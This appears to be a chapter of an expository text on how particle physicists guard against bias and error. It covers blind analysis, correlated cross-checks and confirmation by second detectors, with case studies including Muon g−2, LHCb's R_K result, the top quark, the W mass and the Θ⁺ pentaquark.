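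A harder case arises when a team opens its signal box and finds events that are clearly background, which an obvious cut would have removed if anyone had remembered to apply it. Klein and Roodman see two acceptable responses. The team can count the events as background and publish a weaker limit, or it can apply the forgotten cut and work out how the late decision affects the statistics. They would like experiments to choose between these responses in advance. If the box contains more events than expected but they look nothing like the expected signal, the team may interpret them as background, but it may not adjust the cuts to remove particular events. As long as the paper discloses such decisions, readers can discount the result.

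### Comparing two analyses of the same data

Many collaborations ask a separate group to analyze the same data as a cross-check. The two results are rarely identical, because each group keeps slightly different events and treats them differently. Reviewers must decide how large a difference is acceptable, and comparing it with the error bars on the two results is misleading.

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the uncertainties of the two results, and let ρ be their correlation, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The expected spread of the difference between the results, σ_Δ, is given by

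$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The last term appears because a fluctuation in the shared data moves both results in the same direction and so cancels in the difference. If both results have the same uncertainty σ, the formula becomes σ_Δ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, σ_Δ is 0.45σ. Two results one error bar apart, which would look compatible on a plot, therefore disagree by 1/0.45, or 2.2 standard deviations.

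| Correlation ρ | Expected spread of the difference | Significance of a difference of one σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14σ | 7.1 |

When the analyses overlap almost completely, the conclusion depends heavily on their correlation ρ, so a group that guesses ρ can make a disagreement look harmless or alarming.

### Choosing the published result in advance

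A collaboration with several internal results has to publish one number. If it chooses after seeing the values, it can reintroduce the bias that each group has avoided. Suppose seven groups analyse the same data equally well, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two results. Each result is unbiased, but the highest of the seven will on average be about 0.4σ too high. A committee that prefers a high value could find a respectable technical reason for choosing that analysis. Lyons therefore advises collaborations to decide how to present the result before looking at the separate numbers.

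Combining all the results can go wrong when they are strongly correlated, even though it seems fairer. Take two results, 10 ± 1 and 12 ± 2, with ρ = 0.9. The standard formula for the most precise weighted average gives the first a weight of 1.57 and the second a weight of −0.57, so the combined value is 8.9, lower than both. Lyons explains that this is not unreasonable, because two closely correlated results probably lie on the same side of the truth. But the answer depends on knowing the correlation well. If ρ is really 0.7, the combined value is 9.6. Experiments at LEP, CERN's previous large collider, commonly avoided the problem by choosing one analysis before they had the values. They quoted its result and used the others as confirmation.

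### How the muon g−2 experiment stayed blind

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab combined almost all of these practices. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet, and g relates the magnet's strength to the muon's spin. The simplest quantum theory gives g = 2, but particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise it slightly. Physicists measure this excess as a = (g − 2)/2, because undiscovered particles would also contribute to it.

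The experimenters had reason to care what the answer was. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured a value that came to differ from the theoretical prediction by about 3.5σ, and Fermilab built the new experiment to find out whether the difference was real. The collaboration's first result, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3σ above the prediction at the time. Everyone who worked on the later data knew what value would support a real difference.

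To measure a, the experimenters stored muons in a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. The muons' spins turned slightly faster than their direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is a frequency of about 229,077 cycles per second. When a muon decays, it emits a positron, the electron's antiparticle. Detectors around the ring register the most energetic positrons most often when the spins point along the direction of travel. The count therefore falls as the muons decay and rises and dips as their spins turn:

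$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-t/\tau}\left[1 + A\cos(\omega_a t - \phi)\right]$$

Here τ is the lifetime of the fast-moving muons (about 64 microseconds), A is the size of the oscillation, φ is its starting point, and ω_a is the frequency the analysts want. They divide ω_a by another frequency that measures the strength of the magnetic field, then use known constants to calculate a from the ratio.

Brookhaven had already used this division of the measurement to keep its analysts blind. According to Klein and Roodman, one group measured the muon frequency and another the magnetic field, and each added its own hidden offset. The groups could discuss their work, but neither could calculate the value of a until both had finished.

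At Fermilab, blinding began in the hardware, with the clock that timed the detector signals. It nominally ran at 40 MHz, but Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that it was set to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. If the clock ran at 39.998 MHz and the analysts assumed 40, every interval would seem slightly too short, and they would measure about 229,088.5 cycles per second instead of 229,077. That error of 50 parts per million is roughly 400 times the experiment's final uncertainty. A second hidden clock let the team check that the first was stable without learning its frequency.

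Only Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration knew the setting. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), which covers the experiment's second result, names Greg Bock and Joe Lykken. Rick Ford joined them for the last result. This arrangement is stronger than an agreement not to look, because nobody who analysed the data could find the answer in a program's settings.

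### Five teams and two kinds of secret

The clock hid the true frequency from everyone, but the analysis teams could still have compared results and drifted towards agreement. Each of the five teams therefore added its own secret software offset to its frequency. Until the offsets matched, no team could tell whether its result was higher or lower than another's.

The teams had good reason to use different methods. If two low-energy positrons hit a detector at almost the same moment, the software can mistake them for one high-energy positron. Low-energy positrons tend to come from decays closer to the detector, so these false events have a slightly different φ. Their rate also falls twice as fast as the number of muons, which makes the average φ drift over time and biases the frequency. Four teams reconstructed individual positrons, using three methods between them, and corrected for these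 overlaps. The fifth measured the total energy in the detectors and did not need to separate the positrons, so an error in the overlap correction should have shown up as a disagreement between the teams' results.

The beam's oscillations could have caused a larger error. Aguillard and colleagues estimate that omitting some of the oscillation terms from the fit would have shifted the frequency by about 800 parts per billion in the first of the four data sets, more than six times the final uncertainty. The teams used several mathematical models of these oscillations.

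The comparison went in steps:

1. Each team completed its analysis with its own offset.
2. Independent reviewers examined the details of each analysis and its systematic uncertainties.
3. The teams changed to a common offset, which was still secret, and compared their results.
4. The collaboration froze every part of the measurement, including the magnetic field and the corrections.
5. It removed the clock's hidden shift and saw the answer.

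The third step exposed small problems. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, report that two of the seven analyses in the final average needed minor changes in how they treated the beam oscillations, which moved the results by a few parts per billion. A comparison like this could bring back a mild form of the stopping problem, since teams have more reason to look for errors when they disagree with their colleagues. But the teams didn't know where the expected value lay, so they could only move towards one another. The changes were also much smaller than the statistical uncertainty of 114 parts per billion.

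To decide whether the teams agreed, the collaboration had to know how much their results should differ. One group's analysis of the first data set shows why this mattered. Counting all the energetic positrons equally gave −98.833 ± 0.200, in parts per million from a reference frequency. Giving more weight to the positrons that carried more information gave −98.729 ± 0.180. The two results differ by 0.104. If they were independent, σ_Δ would be 0.27 and the difference would be trivial, at 0.4 standard deviations. But for two such analyses of the same data, ρ is close to the ratio of the smaller uncertainty to the larger, which is 0.9 here. Putting ρ = σ₂/σ₁ into the formula gives

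$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2 = 0.200^2 - 0.180^2$$

and σ_Δ is 0.087. The difference is really 1.2 standard deviations, which is acceptable but far less comfortable.

The correlation between different teams' results is harder to calculate, so the collaboration measured the expected spread directly. It made 200 artificial versions of each data set by drawing blocks of about ten minutes of data at random, with some blocks repeated and others left out. The analysts then calculated how much the difference between two analyses varied across these versions. By this standard, all 20 results agreed. Seven of them went into the final value and 13 served as cross-checks. The collaboration took a simple average of the seven because the most precise weighted average would have depended on correlations it could not determine well enough.

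Two more teams, also blinded and with separate software, analysed the magnetic field and got consistent results. Among the checks of the field's calibration with other kinds of probe, one differed by 1.7 standard deviations and another had shown inconsistencies in its early rounds. The collaboration added 25 parts per billion to the calibration uncertainty to allow for these discrepancies.

### The final value and the errors that blinding missed

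In 2025, the collaboration published its final value from six years of data:

$$a = 0.001\,165\,920\,705 \pm 0.000\,000\,000\,148$$

The uncertainty is 127 parts per billion, slightly below the experiment's goal of about 140. Including the older Brookhaven data reduces it only to 124. By then theorists had revised their prediction, and the new one agreed with the measurement.

While preparing the last data set, the analysts also found three faults in their earlier work. They had underestimated the effect of small, slow changes in the detectors' response, they had not fully understood a brief disturbance of the magnetic field, and one part of a correction had the wrong sign. All three errors shifted the result in the same direction. Correcting them moved the first result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98, about half the second result's uncertainty. Aguillard and colleagues note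 that they settled these changes before unblinding the new data, so they couldn't have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

The wrong sign shows the limits of these methods. It was an ordinary mistake, yet it went undetected through a blind analysis, work by several teams and internal review. Blinding ensured that the correction was honest, but finding the mistake took more data and further study.

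### LHCb's missing electrons, which were never electrons

LHCb had a more serious failure when it tested whether electrons and muons behave alike. The Standard Model predicts that they do, apart from the effects of their different masses. The test compared the rates of two rare decays of the B⁺ meson, one into a kaon and two muons and the other into a kaon, an electron and a positron. The ratio of these rates, R_K, should be 1 to within about 1%.

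In 2021, LHCb reported that the ratio was about 0.85, below the Standard Model prediction with a significance of 3.1σ. By the usual convention, this was evidence that the Standard Model was wrong. *$b\to s\ell\ell$ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (Langenbruch, 2023) shows that LHCb's measurements of several related ratios also seemed to lie below the prediction, and that theorists had proposed many models with new particles to explain the deviations.

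Electrons are harder to measure than muons at LHCb, because they lose energy by radiating as they pass through the detector. To cancel most of this difference, the analysts compared each rare decay with a much more common one that leaves the same particles behind. In the common decay, the lepton pair (the two muons, or the electron and positron) comes from a particle called the J/ψ, which other experiments have shown to produce muons and electrons equally often. With N for the number of decays after correction for those the detector misses, the ratio is

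$$R_K = \frac{N(K\mu\mu)\,/\,N(K\,J/\psi\to\mu\mu)}{N(Kee)\,/\,N(K\,J/\psi\to ee)}$$

The analysts also used J/ψ decays for a test they had to pass before they could evaluate R_K. The corrected rates of decay to muons and to electrons should be equal. A similar check uses a heavier relative of the J/ψ.

In December 2022, LHCb published a new analysis that measured R_K together with a companion ratio. In the range where the anomaly had appeared, Aaij, Abdelmotteleb and colleagues (2022), in *Test of lepton universality in $b \rightarrow s \ell^+ \ell^-$ decays*, found R_K = 0.949 with an uncertainty of about 0.047, which is 1.1σ below 1. The other three measurements in the paper also agreed with the Standard Model.

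The difference came mainly from hadrons (particles made of quarks, such as pions and kaons) that the detector had mistaken for electrons. Each one added a false electron decay to the denominator of R_K, lowering the ratio. Stricter electron identification removed many of them and raised R_K by 0.064. Estimating how many remained and including them in the fit raised it by another 0.038. The change from 0.85 to 0.95 means that the electron count had been about 12% too high.

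The formula for overlapping data applies here because the 2021 and 2022 results came largely from the same collisions. Langenbruch gives the statistical scatter allowed between them as 0.033. The shift was 0.102, about 3.1 times what chance should produce, so it had to come mostly from the method. If the results had been independent, each with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.04, the same shift would have been only 1.7 standard deviations. By contrast, statistical fluctuations can explain most of the change in the companion ratio, because its new data set was much larger than the old one.

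### Why did the earlier review miss it?

The technical cause suggests several answers, though it can't show what the reviewers discussed. The analysis had to pass a test, which showed that LHCb had correctly estimated how many real electrons and muons its detector missed. The test was much less sensitive to false electrons in the rare decay, because J/ψ decays are so common that a similar number of false events among them would barely change the total. Even the 2022 analysis passes the test with no sign of trouble from the false electrons.

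The usual way of checking backgrounds also made the problem look small. Analysts simulated particular decays that might imitate the signal and estimated how many would pass the cuts. Aaij and colleagues found that each background was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But there are many such decays, some poorly understood, and their total was not necessarily small. A reviewer who approved each background separately could miss this. For the new analysis, LHCb measured the total from data instead. The team selected particles that failed the electron test, a sample rich in hadrons, and used known misidentification rates to calculate how many similar particles would have passed.

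A simple stability check reveals the fault. In the companion paper, *Measurement of lepton universality parameters* (2022), the analysts left the false electrons out of the fit and made the electron identification stricter step by step. The ratios drifted at first, then levelled off at values that agreed with the full analysis. When the analysts put the false electrons back into the fit, the drift disappeared. In principle, reviewers could ask for this check before unblinding, because a hidden offset conceals a result's value but not how much it changes.

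The earlier low results may have made another one seem more believable, but there is no direct evidence of this. A background that everyone underestimated would have produced the same answer even if the analysts had no expectations.

### Do second analyses protect against bias?

Klein and Roodman say that second analyses can bring new ideas and healthy competition as well as catch errors. They don't count them as blind analysis if each group can calculate a meaningful answer by itself. Their reasoning is sound, because two groups that know the expected value can both stop looking for errors when they reach it, and their agreement will then seem to confirm the result. Groups that can see each other's numbers may also converge for the sake of agreement.

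The muon experiment shows that this weakness is avoidable. Klein and Roodman recommend separate hidden offsets followed by a common one, so that a second group can't copy either the expected value or the first group's answer. This takes considerably more work. Five teams did what one could have done, and their final comparison led to changes of only a few parts per billion. The other four teams contributed more than those small changes suggest, however, because a team that had mishandled the beam oscillations could have been wrong by hundreds of parts per billion.

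Second analyses can catch errors that blinding does not prevent, as LHCb found when a new analysis with different cuts exposed particles misidentified as electrons. That analysis would have been more useful had it been done before the 2021 paper. A second group using the same electron identification would probably have repeated the error, so reviewers who commission a cross-check need to ask which assumptions it will change.

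The errors that physicists later found in both experiments were mistakes of method. This doesn't show that second analyses matter more than blinding, because physicists can find a mistake years later and measure how much it changed the result, but they can't observe a bias that blinding prevented.

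## Confirmation by a second detector

A fault in a detector affects every team that analyses its data. A second detector at the same accelerator can guard against this. Fermilab's Tevatron had CDF and D0, and the Large Hadron Collider has ATLAS and CMS. All four were designed to study many kinds of collision, so physicists can check most results from one detector against data from the other at the same accelerator.

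### Why build two?

Garisto (2011), in *Perhaps no “bump” in the data*, says that a primary reason for having more than one experiment at a collider is to reproduce unexpected findings. Grannis (2026), in *The Search for the Top Quark*, recalls, however, that Fermilab first planned only one general-purpose detector for the Tevatron. In 1981 Fermilab's director, Leon Lederman, visited CERN, where two experiments shared a collider, and then asked for a small, simple second experiment that would run for a year or two. A committee rejected all 19 proposals, and Fermilab appointed Grannis to form a collaboration for a more ambitious experiment, which became D0.

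The two detectors worked differently. CDF had tracking chambers inside a strong magnet, which bent the paths of charged particles so that physicists could measure their momentum. For the run that began in 1992, it added a silicon detector that could identify particles containing bottom quarks by the short distance they travel before decaying. D0 had no central magnet and relied more on a finely divided calorimeter, which absorbs particles to measure their energy. The collaborations also had separate members and analysis tools.

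CDF and D0 shared the beam, the theory they tested and much of their simulation software. In the 2011 dispute described below, both simulated their main background with the program ALPGEN and passed the output to PYTHIA, which models how quarks and gluons turn into jets. Agreement between the two experiments was therefore a better test of the detectors and the teams than of the simulated physics.

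*Fermilab's DZero weighs in on an unexpected CDF result* (Riesselmann and Yurkewicz, 2011) reports that CDF and DZero had published more than 500 measurements in ten years and agreed more than 99% of the time. It doesn't define agreement, and the rate depends on the definition. If differences larger than 2σ counted as disagreement, chance alone should produce disagreement in about 5% of comparisons.

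### What a second excess is worth

A second detector also helps rule out false signals that arise from searching in many places. Suppose one team searches 100 independent masses and finds a 3σ excess at one of them. Background alone would produce at least one such excess about 13% of the time. The second team needs to check only that mass, where its chance of a false 3σ excess is 0.00135. The chance that background produces both excesses is 0.13 × 0.00135, or about 1.7 in 10,000. If theory or earlier data had fixed the mass before either team looked, the chance would be 0.00135², or about 2 in a million.

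That last figure is the chance that both experiments reach 3σ, and it overstates their combined evidence. An excess of 4σ in one and 2σ in the other would be about as convincing, so a fair calculation has to count such outcomes too. For two independent and equally sensitive experiments with significances S₁ and S₂, a standard combination is

$$S = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two 3σ excesses then make 4.2σ, which background alone would match or exceed about once in 90,000 tries.

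These calculations fail if the experiments share an error. Two detectors can also show similar fluctuations by chance, as ATLAS and CMS did when both saw an excess at 750 GeV that disappeared with more data.

### The top quark, 1995

Physicists had expected a sixth quark, the top, since the discovery of the bottom quark in the 1970s, but no theory predicted its mass. In 1984, the UA1 collaboration at CERN claimed clear evidence for a top quark with a mass between 30 and 50 GeV. According to Grannis, physicists later attributed the excess to underestimated backgrounds. The top quark's mass is about 173 GeV.

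In 1994, after eight months of internal debate, CDF published a 2.8σ excess of top quark candidates and estimated the quark's mass at 174 ± 16 GeV. D0 had similar sensitivity but saw an excess of only 1.5σ. Fermilab's engineers then found and corrected a rotated magnet in the accelerator, and by the end of the year the experiments had about three times as much data.

CDF kept the analysis from its 1994 paper, while D0 tightened its cuts to suit a heavier top quark. D0 chose the new cuts using simulated top quarks and its standard background estimates. These cuts rejected 3.7 times as much background while keeping 70% of the signal. In 1995, *Observation of Top Quark Production in Pbar-P Collisions*, by Abe, Akimoto and colleagues, reported CDF's excess at 4.8σ. *Observation of the Top Quark*, by Abachi, Abbott and colleagues, reported that D0 had found 17 events where it expected 3.8 from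 background, an excess of 4.6σ.

Neither result reached 5σ, but the formula above gives a combined 6.6σ if they were independent. The teams also identified top quarks in different ways. A top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. CDF picked out the bottom quarks, mainly with its silicon detector. D0 had no silicon detector and relied largely on the total energy of the jets and how evenly they spread out. A fault in one method would not have produced a false signal in the other.

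CDF measured a top quark mass of 176 ± 13 GeV and D0 measured 199 ± 30 GeV, a difference of only 0.7 standard deviations. D0's physicists knew CDF's earlier value of 174 GeV, and their higher result shows no sign that they steered towards it. This is weak evidence, however, because D0's uncertainty was so large.

### An excess in only one detector

In April 2011, CDF's *Invariant Mass Distribution of Jet Pairs* (2011) reported more events than expected containing a W boson and two jets. The extra events clustered where the combined mass of the jets was between 120 and 160 GeV. The excess had a significance of 3.2σ and could have come from an unknown particle with a production cross section (a measure of how likely collisions are to produce it) of about 4 picobarns. Sekaric (2011) reports that the significance rose to 4.1σ when CDF added more data.

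D0 answered within two months. Abazov, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Bounds on an anomalous dijet resonance in W+jets production*, used as much data as CDF's first paper and nearly the same cuts. This left D0 little room to tune its selection towards the answer it wanted. To stay close to CDF's method, D0 also left out some corrections it normally made to its simulations, then checked that including them would not change the conclusion.

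The team found no significant excess. To show that it could have detected one, it added a simulated 4-picobarn signal to its data and repeated the analysis, and the signal stood out clearly. The real data ruled out a particle produced at that rate, with a significance of 4.3σ.

Fermilab set up a joint task force to study the disagreement. Garisto noted at the time that a real but weaker signal might have fluctuated up in CDF and down in D0. D0's data had a 2% chance of being compatible with a rate of 2 picobarns.

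The explanation came from CDF. In 2014, Aaltonen, Amerio and colleagues, in *Invariant-mass distribution of jet pairs produced in association with a W boson* (2014), first repeated the old analysis on CDF's full data set, about twice as large as the original. The excess was still there, at 4.2σ. They then corrected two faults:

- The simulation gave jets from gluons too much energy. To match the data, the team had to lower it by about 8%, while jets from quarks needed almost no change. With this correction, the events containing muons agreed with the Standard Model, but those containing electrons still did not.
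- Some supposed electrons were really jets. CDF had modelled this background with jets that narrowly failed its electron test, but their energies differed from those of the jets that passed. After the team corrected for this, the electron events agreed as well.

The excess had grown with more data because its cause was systematic. Only a different detector or a better calibration could expose it.

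D0's test alone was less decisive than its 4.3σ suggests. CDF's old method gave a rate of 2.4 ± 0.6 picobarns on the full data, instead of 4. D0's best estimate was 0.8 ± 0.8, so the two differed by only about 1.5 standard deviations. ATLAS and CMS had also failed to find the excess, which strengthened the case against it. However, none of these null results could show what had gone wrong at CDF.

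### The Higgs boson, 2012

A second team that has seen a first result knows where to look, but also what to expect. ATLAS and CMS both faced this problem with the Higgs boson. By early 2012, each had a local excess of about 3σ near 125 GeV in its 2011 data, mostly from pairs of photons. *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (2015), a thesis by a member of CMS, puts the global significance of ATLAS's excess at only about 2σ.

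The teams therefore hid the new data at masses around the bump, as Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes. At CMS, the photon team first had to win the collaboration's approval by showing its expected results: how strongly the analysis should exclude a Higgs boson if there were none, and how large an excess it should find if there were one. About a week later, in mid-June, the team unblinded the data and saw clear excesses around 125 GeV.

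ATLAS unblinded its data the same month. *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014), a personal account from inside the collaboration, reports that a graduate student presented the first successful combination of the data on 25 June, with a significance of 5.08σ.

ATLAS's discovery paper, *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), reports a local significance of 5.9σ and a mass of 126.0 GeV. CMS's paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), reports 5.0σ, below the 5.8σ expected from a Higgs boson, and a mass of 125.3 GeV. Each experiment met the 5σ standard without the other's data, and the measured masses differ by 0.8 standard deviations.

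Only some of this evidence was blind, because both significances include the 2011 data, which the analysts had already seen. ATLAS had also since improved its analysis of some of those data. The hidden 2012 data provided the cleaner test, because the bumps in the 2011 data had already fixed the mass to examine.

### An excess of top quarks

A second detector can also confirm an excess without establishing its cause. CMS's *Observation of a pseudoscalar excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (2025) reported more pairs of top quarks and antiquarks than a standard calculation predicts. The extra pairs appeared near the threshold, the lowest combined mass a pair can have, about twice the top quark's mass. ATLAS later reported an excess there too.

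The leading interpretation is toponium, a partly bound state of a top quark and its antiquark. Physicists had long thought this hard to observe because a top quark decays in about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, before it can form an ordinary composite particle. The standard calculation treats the two quarks as unbound, but another approximation to the same theory predicts an excess like the one CMS saw. Using a simplified model of toponium, CMS measured the extra production as 8.8 picobarns, with an uncertainty of just over 1 picobarn.

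The angles of the decay products also fit toponium, but a new particle with similar mass and spin properties could look much the same. To tell them apart, physicists need a more accurate prediction of how ordinary top quarks behave near the threshold. A second detector can't provide that prediction because both experiments rely on theorists for it.

### The mass of the W boson

The W boson's mass is a harder case because several experiments have measured it and one disagrees with the rest. The Standard Model predicts the mass precisely, so a W heavier than predicted could be a sign of undiscovered particles. CDF's analysts hid their answer while they worked, and the value they published in 2022 was well above the others. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) then gave a much lower value that was almost as precise as CDF's.

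| Experiment | W mass (MeV) |
|---|---|
| CDF | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| LEP experiments combined | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | 80,375 ± 23 |
| ATLAS, as used in the 2023 combination | 80,370 ± 19 |
| CMS | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| LHCb | 80,354 ± 32 |

The CDF and CMS measurements differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the expected spread of the difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, so the disagreement is 5.4σ. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, and an unconscious preference among CDF's analysts is not one either if the blinding worked. The disagreement therefore points to a systematic error in at least one of the measurements.

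The errors are not fully independent, because experiments at proton colliders rely on similar models of the proton. When a W boson decays into a neutrino and an electron or muon, the neutrino escapes undetected, so analysts can't calculate the W's mass directly from its decay products. They simulate the momentum of the electron or muon for many possible W masses and find the mass that best fits the data. But this momentum also depends on how the W was moving, which depends on how the quarks and gluons in the colliding protons shared the protons' momentum. Physicists describe this sharing with parton distribution functions, which they fit to data from many earlier experiments. Several groups publish competing sets of these functions.

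*Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023), by a joint working group on results from the Tevatron and the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same proton models to recalculate the measurements that existed before CMS's. The choice among seven models moves the average of CDF and D0 by up to 25 MeV, but the two results move together. For example, changing from ABMP16 to NNPDF3.1 raises CDF's result by 16 MeV and D0's by 17, so the gap shrinks only from 62 MeV to 61. An error in the proton model could therefore make both values wrong without explaining why they disagree.

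The working group also found a weakness in ResBos, versions of which both Tevatron experiments, CDF and D0, had used to simulate W bosons. The program approximated the angles at which the decay products emerge, and its predictions do not match later measurements at the Large Hadron Collider. Correcting the angles lowers the W masses from the separate fits behind each result by 8 to 13 MeV for CDF and 6 to 16 MeV for D0. CDF had already allowed for this in its published value, so the correction doesn't remove the disagreement. The error raised the fitted masses in both experiments by similar amounts, so comparing CDF only with D0 would have been a poor way to find it.

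A change in the proton model affects experiments at the two colliders differently, because one collided protons with antiprotons and the other collides protons with protons. Amoroso and colleagues accounted for this when they combined the results. With CT18, the proton model that best matched other data on W and Z bosons, all the measurements together gave a W boson mass of 80,394.6 ± 11.5 MeV. Measurements of the same quantity would scatter this widely only 0.5% of the time, so the group regards that average as disfavoured.

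They then left out each experiment in turn. Without CDF, the chance rose to 91% and the average fell to 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV, which is 3.6σ below CDF's value calculated with the same set. The shared model makes this disagreement more significant, as overlapping data did for LHCb's two results. CDF's uncertainty with CT18 is 16.1 MeV, so if its value and the average were independent, they would differ by only 3.0σ.

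The same caution applies to the 5.4σ disagreement between CDF and CMS, which uses CDF's published uncertainty and so relies on a proton model with smaller stated errors. With the larger uncertainty that the CT18 proton model gives for CDF, the disagreement falls to about 3.8σ. This figure does not account for errors the two experiments share.

CMS's value agrees with the average that excludes CDF, and is 9 MeV below it. This makes an error specific to CDF the more likely explanation, but comparing final values can't show what that error is or prove that it exists. CDF's separate fits to electrons and muons agree reasonably well with each other, so a fault would probably have to affect both. The excess in W bosons and jets disappeared when CDF found specific mistakes in its simulation and background estimate, but comparisons of the W mass have not revealed a mistake of that kind.

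### Rivalry between collaborations

A rival team has a strong motive to look for mistakes the original team might miss. D0 tested CDF's 2011 excess quickly and had nothing to lose if the supposed particle turned out not to exist. But a rival can also be too ready to find nothing, so it was useful that D0 also tested whether its analysis would detect an added signal.

Rivalry can also make teams rush. Grannis describes a discussion during the race for the top quark in which members of an unnamed collaboration wanted more work on differences between their analyses. They were told there was no time, because the other collaboration was about to announce its result.

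Fermilab's director, John Peoples, had tried to reduce this pressure with a rule that if one collaboration brought him a discovery paper, the other would have a week to finish its own so they could publish together. CDF submitted its draft to Peoples on 17 February 1995. D0 already had a draft and spent a few more days checking it, and both collaborations sent their papers to the journal on 24 February. Grannis thinks the rule removed much of the fear of being beaten and gave the teams more time to check their work. A week is long enough to finish checking a nearly complete analysis, but too short to start an independent one.

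The teams kept their unpublished results from each other, which prevented them from copying unfinished work. D0 hid its analysis files in a directory meant for a different subject, under the name CUCKOO. A married couple with one spouse in each collaboration said they didn't discuss the work at home. Still, one spokesman had his assistant phone the other group's assistant to ask whether a paper was under way. Secrecy also couldn't hide published results, so D0 knew CDF's 1994 top quark mass, just as ATLAS and CMS knew about each other's bumps at 125 GeV. Only blinding could hide from the people analyzing the data whether a new result matched one already published.

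Once results were public, the rival teams needed to cooperate. The 2011 task force included members of both Tevatron collaborations, and the W-mass group had to reproduce how each detector measured particles before it could compare their results fairly.

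## Signals that several groups reported and that then disappeared

Physicists who repeat a published search know which answer would confirm it. In 2003 and 2004, ten experiments reported a particle called the Θ⁺ (theta-plus), nine of them after the first had announced its result. The particle almost certainly does not exist. In 2015, ATLAS and CMS both saw more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV, but the excess disappeared when they collected more data.

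### Ten reports of a pentaquark

The Θ⁺ was a proposed pentaquark, a particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. Protons and similar particles contain three quarks. In 1997, Diakonov, Petrov and Polyakov predicted a pentaquark with a mass of about 1530 MeV and a width (the natural spread in an unstable particle's mass) of 15 MeV or less. It would contain a strange antiquark, which would give it a property that no three-quark particle can have.

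The first report came from LEPS, an experiment at the SPring-8 accelerator in Japan. Its physicists had designed the detector to study a different particle, but they looked for a pentaquark partly because of the prediction. They fired photons at a plastic target containing carbon and selected events with a positive and a negative kaon. A photon that hit a neutron might produce a negative kaon and a Θ⁺, which would decay into a positive kaon and a neutron. LEPS did not detect the neutron, so the analysts calculated the mass of whatever had recoiled against the negative kaon, correcting for the motion of neutrons inside the carbon nucleus.

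In *Evidence for Narrow S=+1 Baryon Resonance in Photo-production from Neutron*, Nakano, Ahn and colleagues applied cuts that reduced 43 million events to 109. They counted 36 events near 1540 MeV and estimated that 17 were background. They divided the excess of 19 by √17 to get a significance of 4.6σ. They do not describe hiding the region around the predicted mass at any step.

After LEPS announced this peak in October 2002, physicists at CLAS, a detector at Jefferson Lab in the United States, began looking for the particle in data they already had, according to *Evidence for the Strangeness S=+1 Pentaquark from LEPS and CLAS Experiments*. In *Observation of an Exotic S=+1 Baryon in Exclusive Photoproduction from the Deuteron*, Stepanyan, Hicks and colleagues reported a narrow peak whose mass and width agreed with the other recent reports. *Evidence for an Exotic Baryon State, Theta+(1540),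 in Photoproduction Reactions*, which summarizes this and a second CLAS analysis, concludes that the data "firmly establish" the particle.

The Particle Data Group (2004), which compiles the field's reference tables, reported that several other groups had searched old or new data near 1530 MeV. It gave the Θ⁺ three stars out of four. The masses below come from the group's later review, *Pentaquark Update* (Trilling, 2006). The significances come from *Reviewing the Evidence for Pentaquarks* (Dzierba, Meyer and Szczepaniak), which recalculated each one more strictly.

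| Experiment | Mass (MeV) | Claimed significance | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEPS | 1540 ± 10 | 4.6σ | 2.6σ |
| DIANA | 1539 ± 2 | 4.4σ | 2.7σ |
| CLAS, deuterium target | 1542 ± 5 | 5.2σ | 3.5σ |
| SAPHIR | 1540 ± 4.5 | 4.8σ | 4.3σ |
| Neutrino bubble chambers | 1533 ± 5 | 6.7σ | 3.0σ |
| CLAS, proton target | 1555 ± 10 | 7.8σ | 3.9σ |
| HERMES | 1528 ± 3.3 | 4.3–6.2σ | 2.7σ |
| ZEUS | 1521.5 (+3.2, −2.3) | 4.6σ | 4.7σ |
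| COSY-TOF | 1530 ± 5 | 4–6σ | 3.7σ |
| SVD-2 | 1526 ± 4.2 | 5.6σ | 2.4σ |

LEPS had calculated the significance of s signal events above a background of b as s/√b, which treats the background as exactly known. Dzierba and colleagues preferred s/√(s + 2b), which also allows for uncertainty in the background estimate. For LEPS this gives 19/√(19 + 34), or 2.6σ. They acknowledge that this formula normally gives too low a value and s/√b too high a value, so the real significance probably lay between the two.

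The disagreement among the reported masses is harder to explain. A particle this narrow must appear at the same mass in every experiment, but they ranged over more than 30 MeV. Fitting the ten masses to a single value gives a χ² of 38.2 for 9 degrees of freedom, and measurements of one particle would scatter that widely only about once in 60,000 times.

### CLAS repeats the measurements

CLAS's physicists were less certain in a later paper, *Search for Pentaquark States with CLAS at Jefferson Lab*. They acknowledged that the signals could be fluctuations or artefacts, and listed dedicated new experiments to settle the question. One of these repeated SAPHIR's measurement with far more data and found no peak. Trilling reports that the experiment's upper limit on Θ⁺ production, relative to that of the well-known Λ(1520) particle, was more than 50 times lower than the value SAPHIR had claimed.

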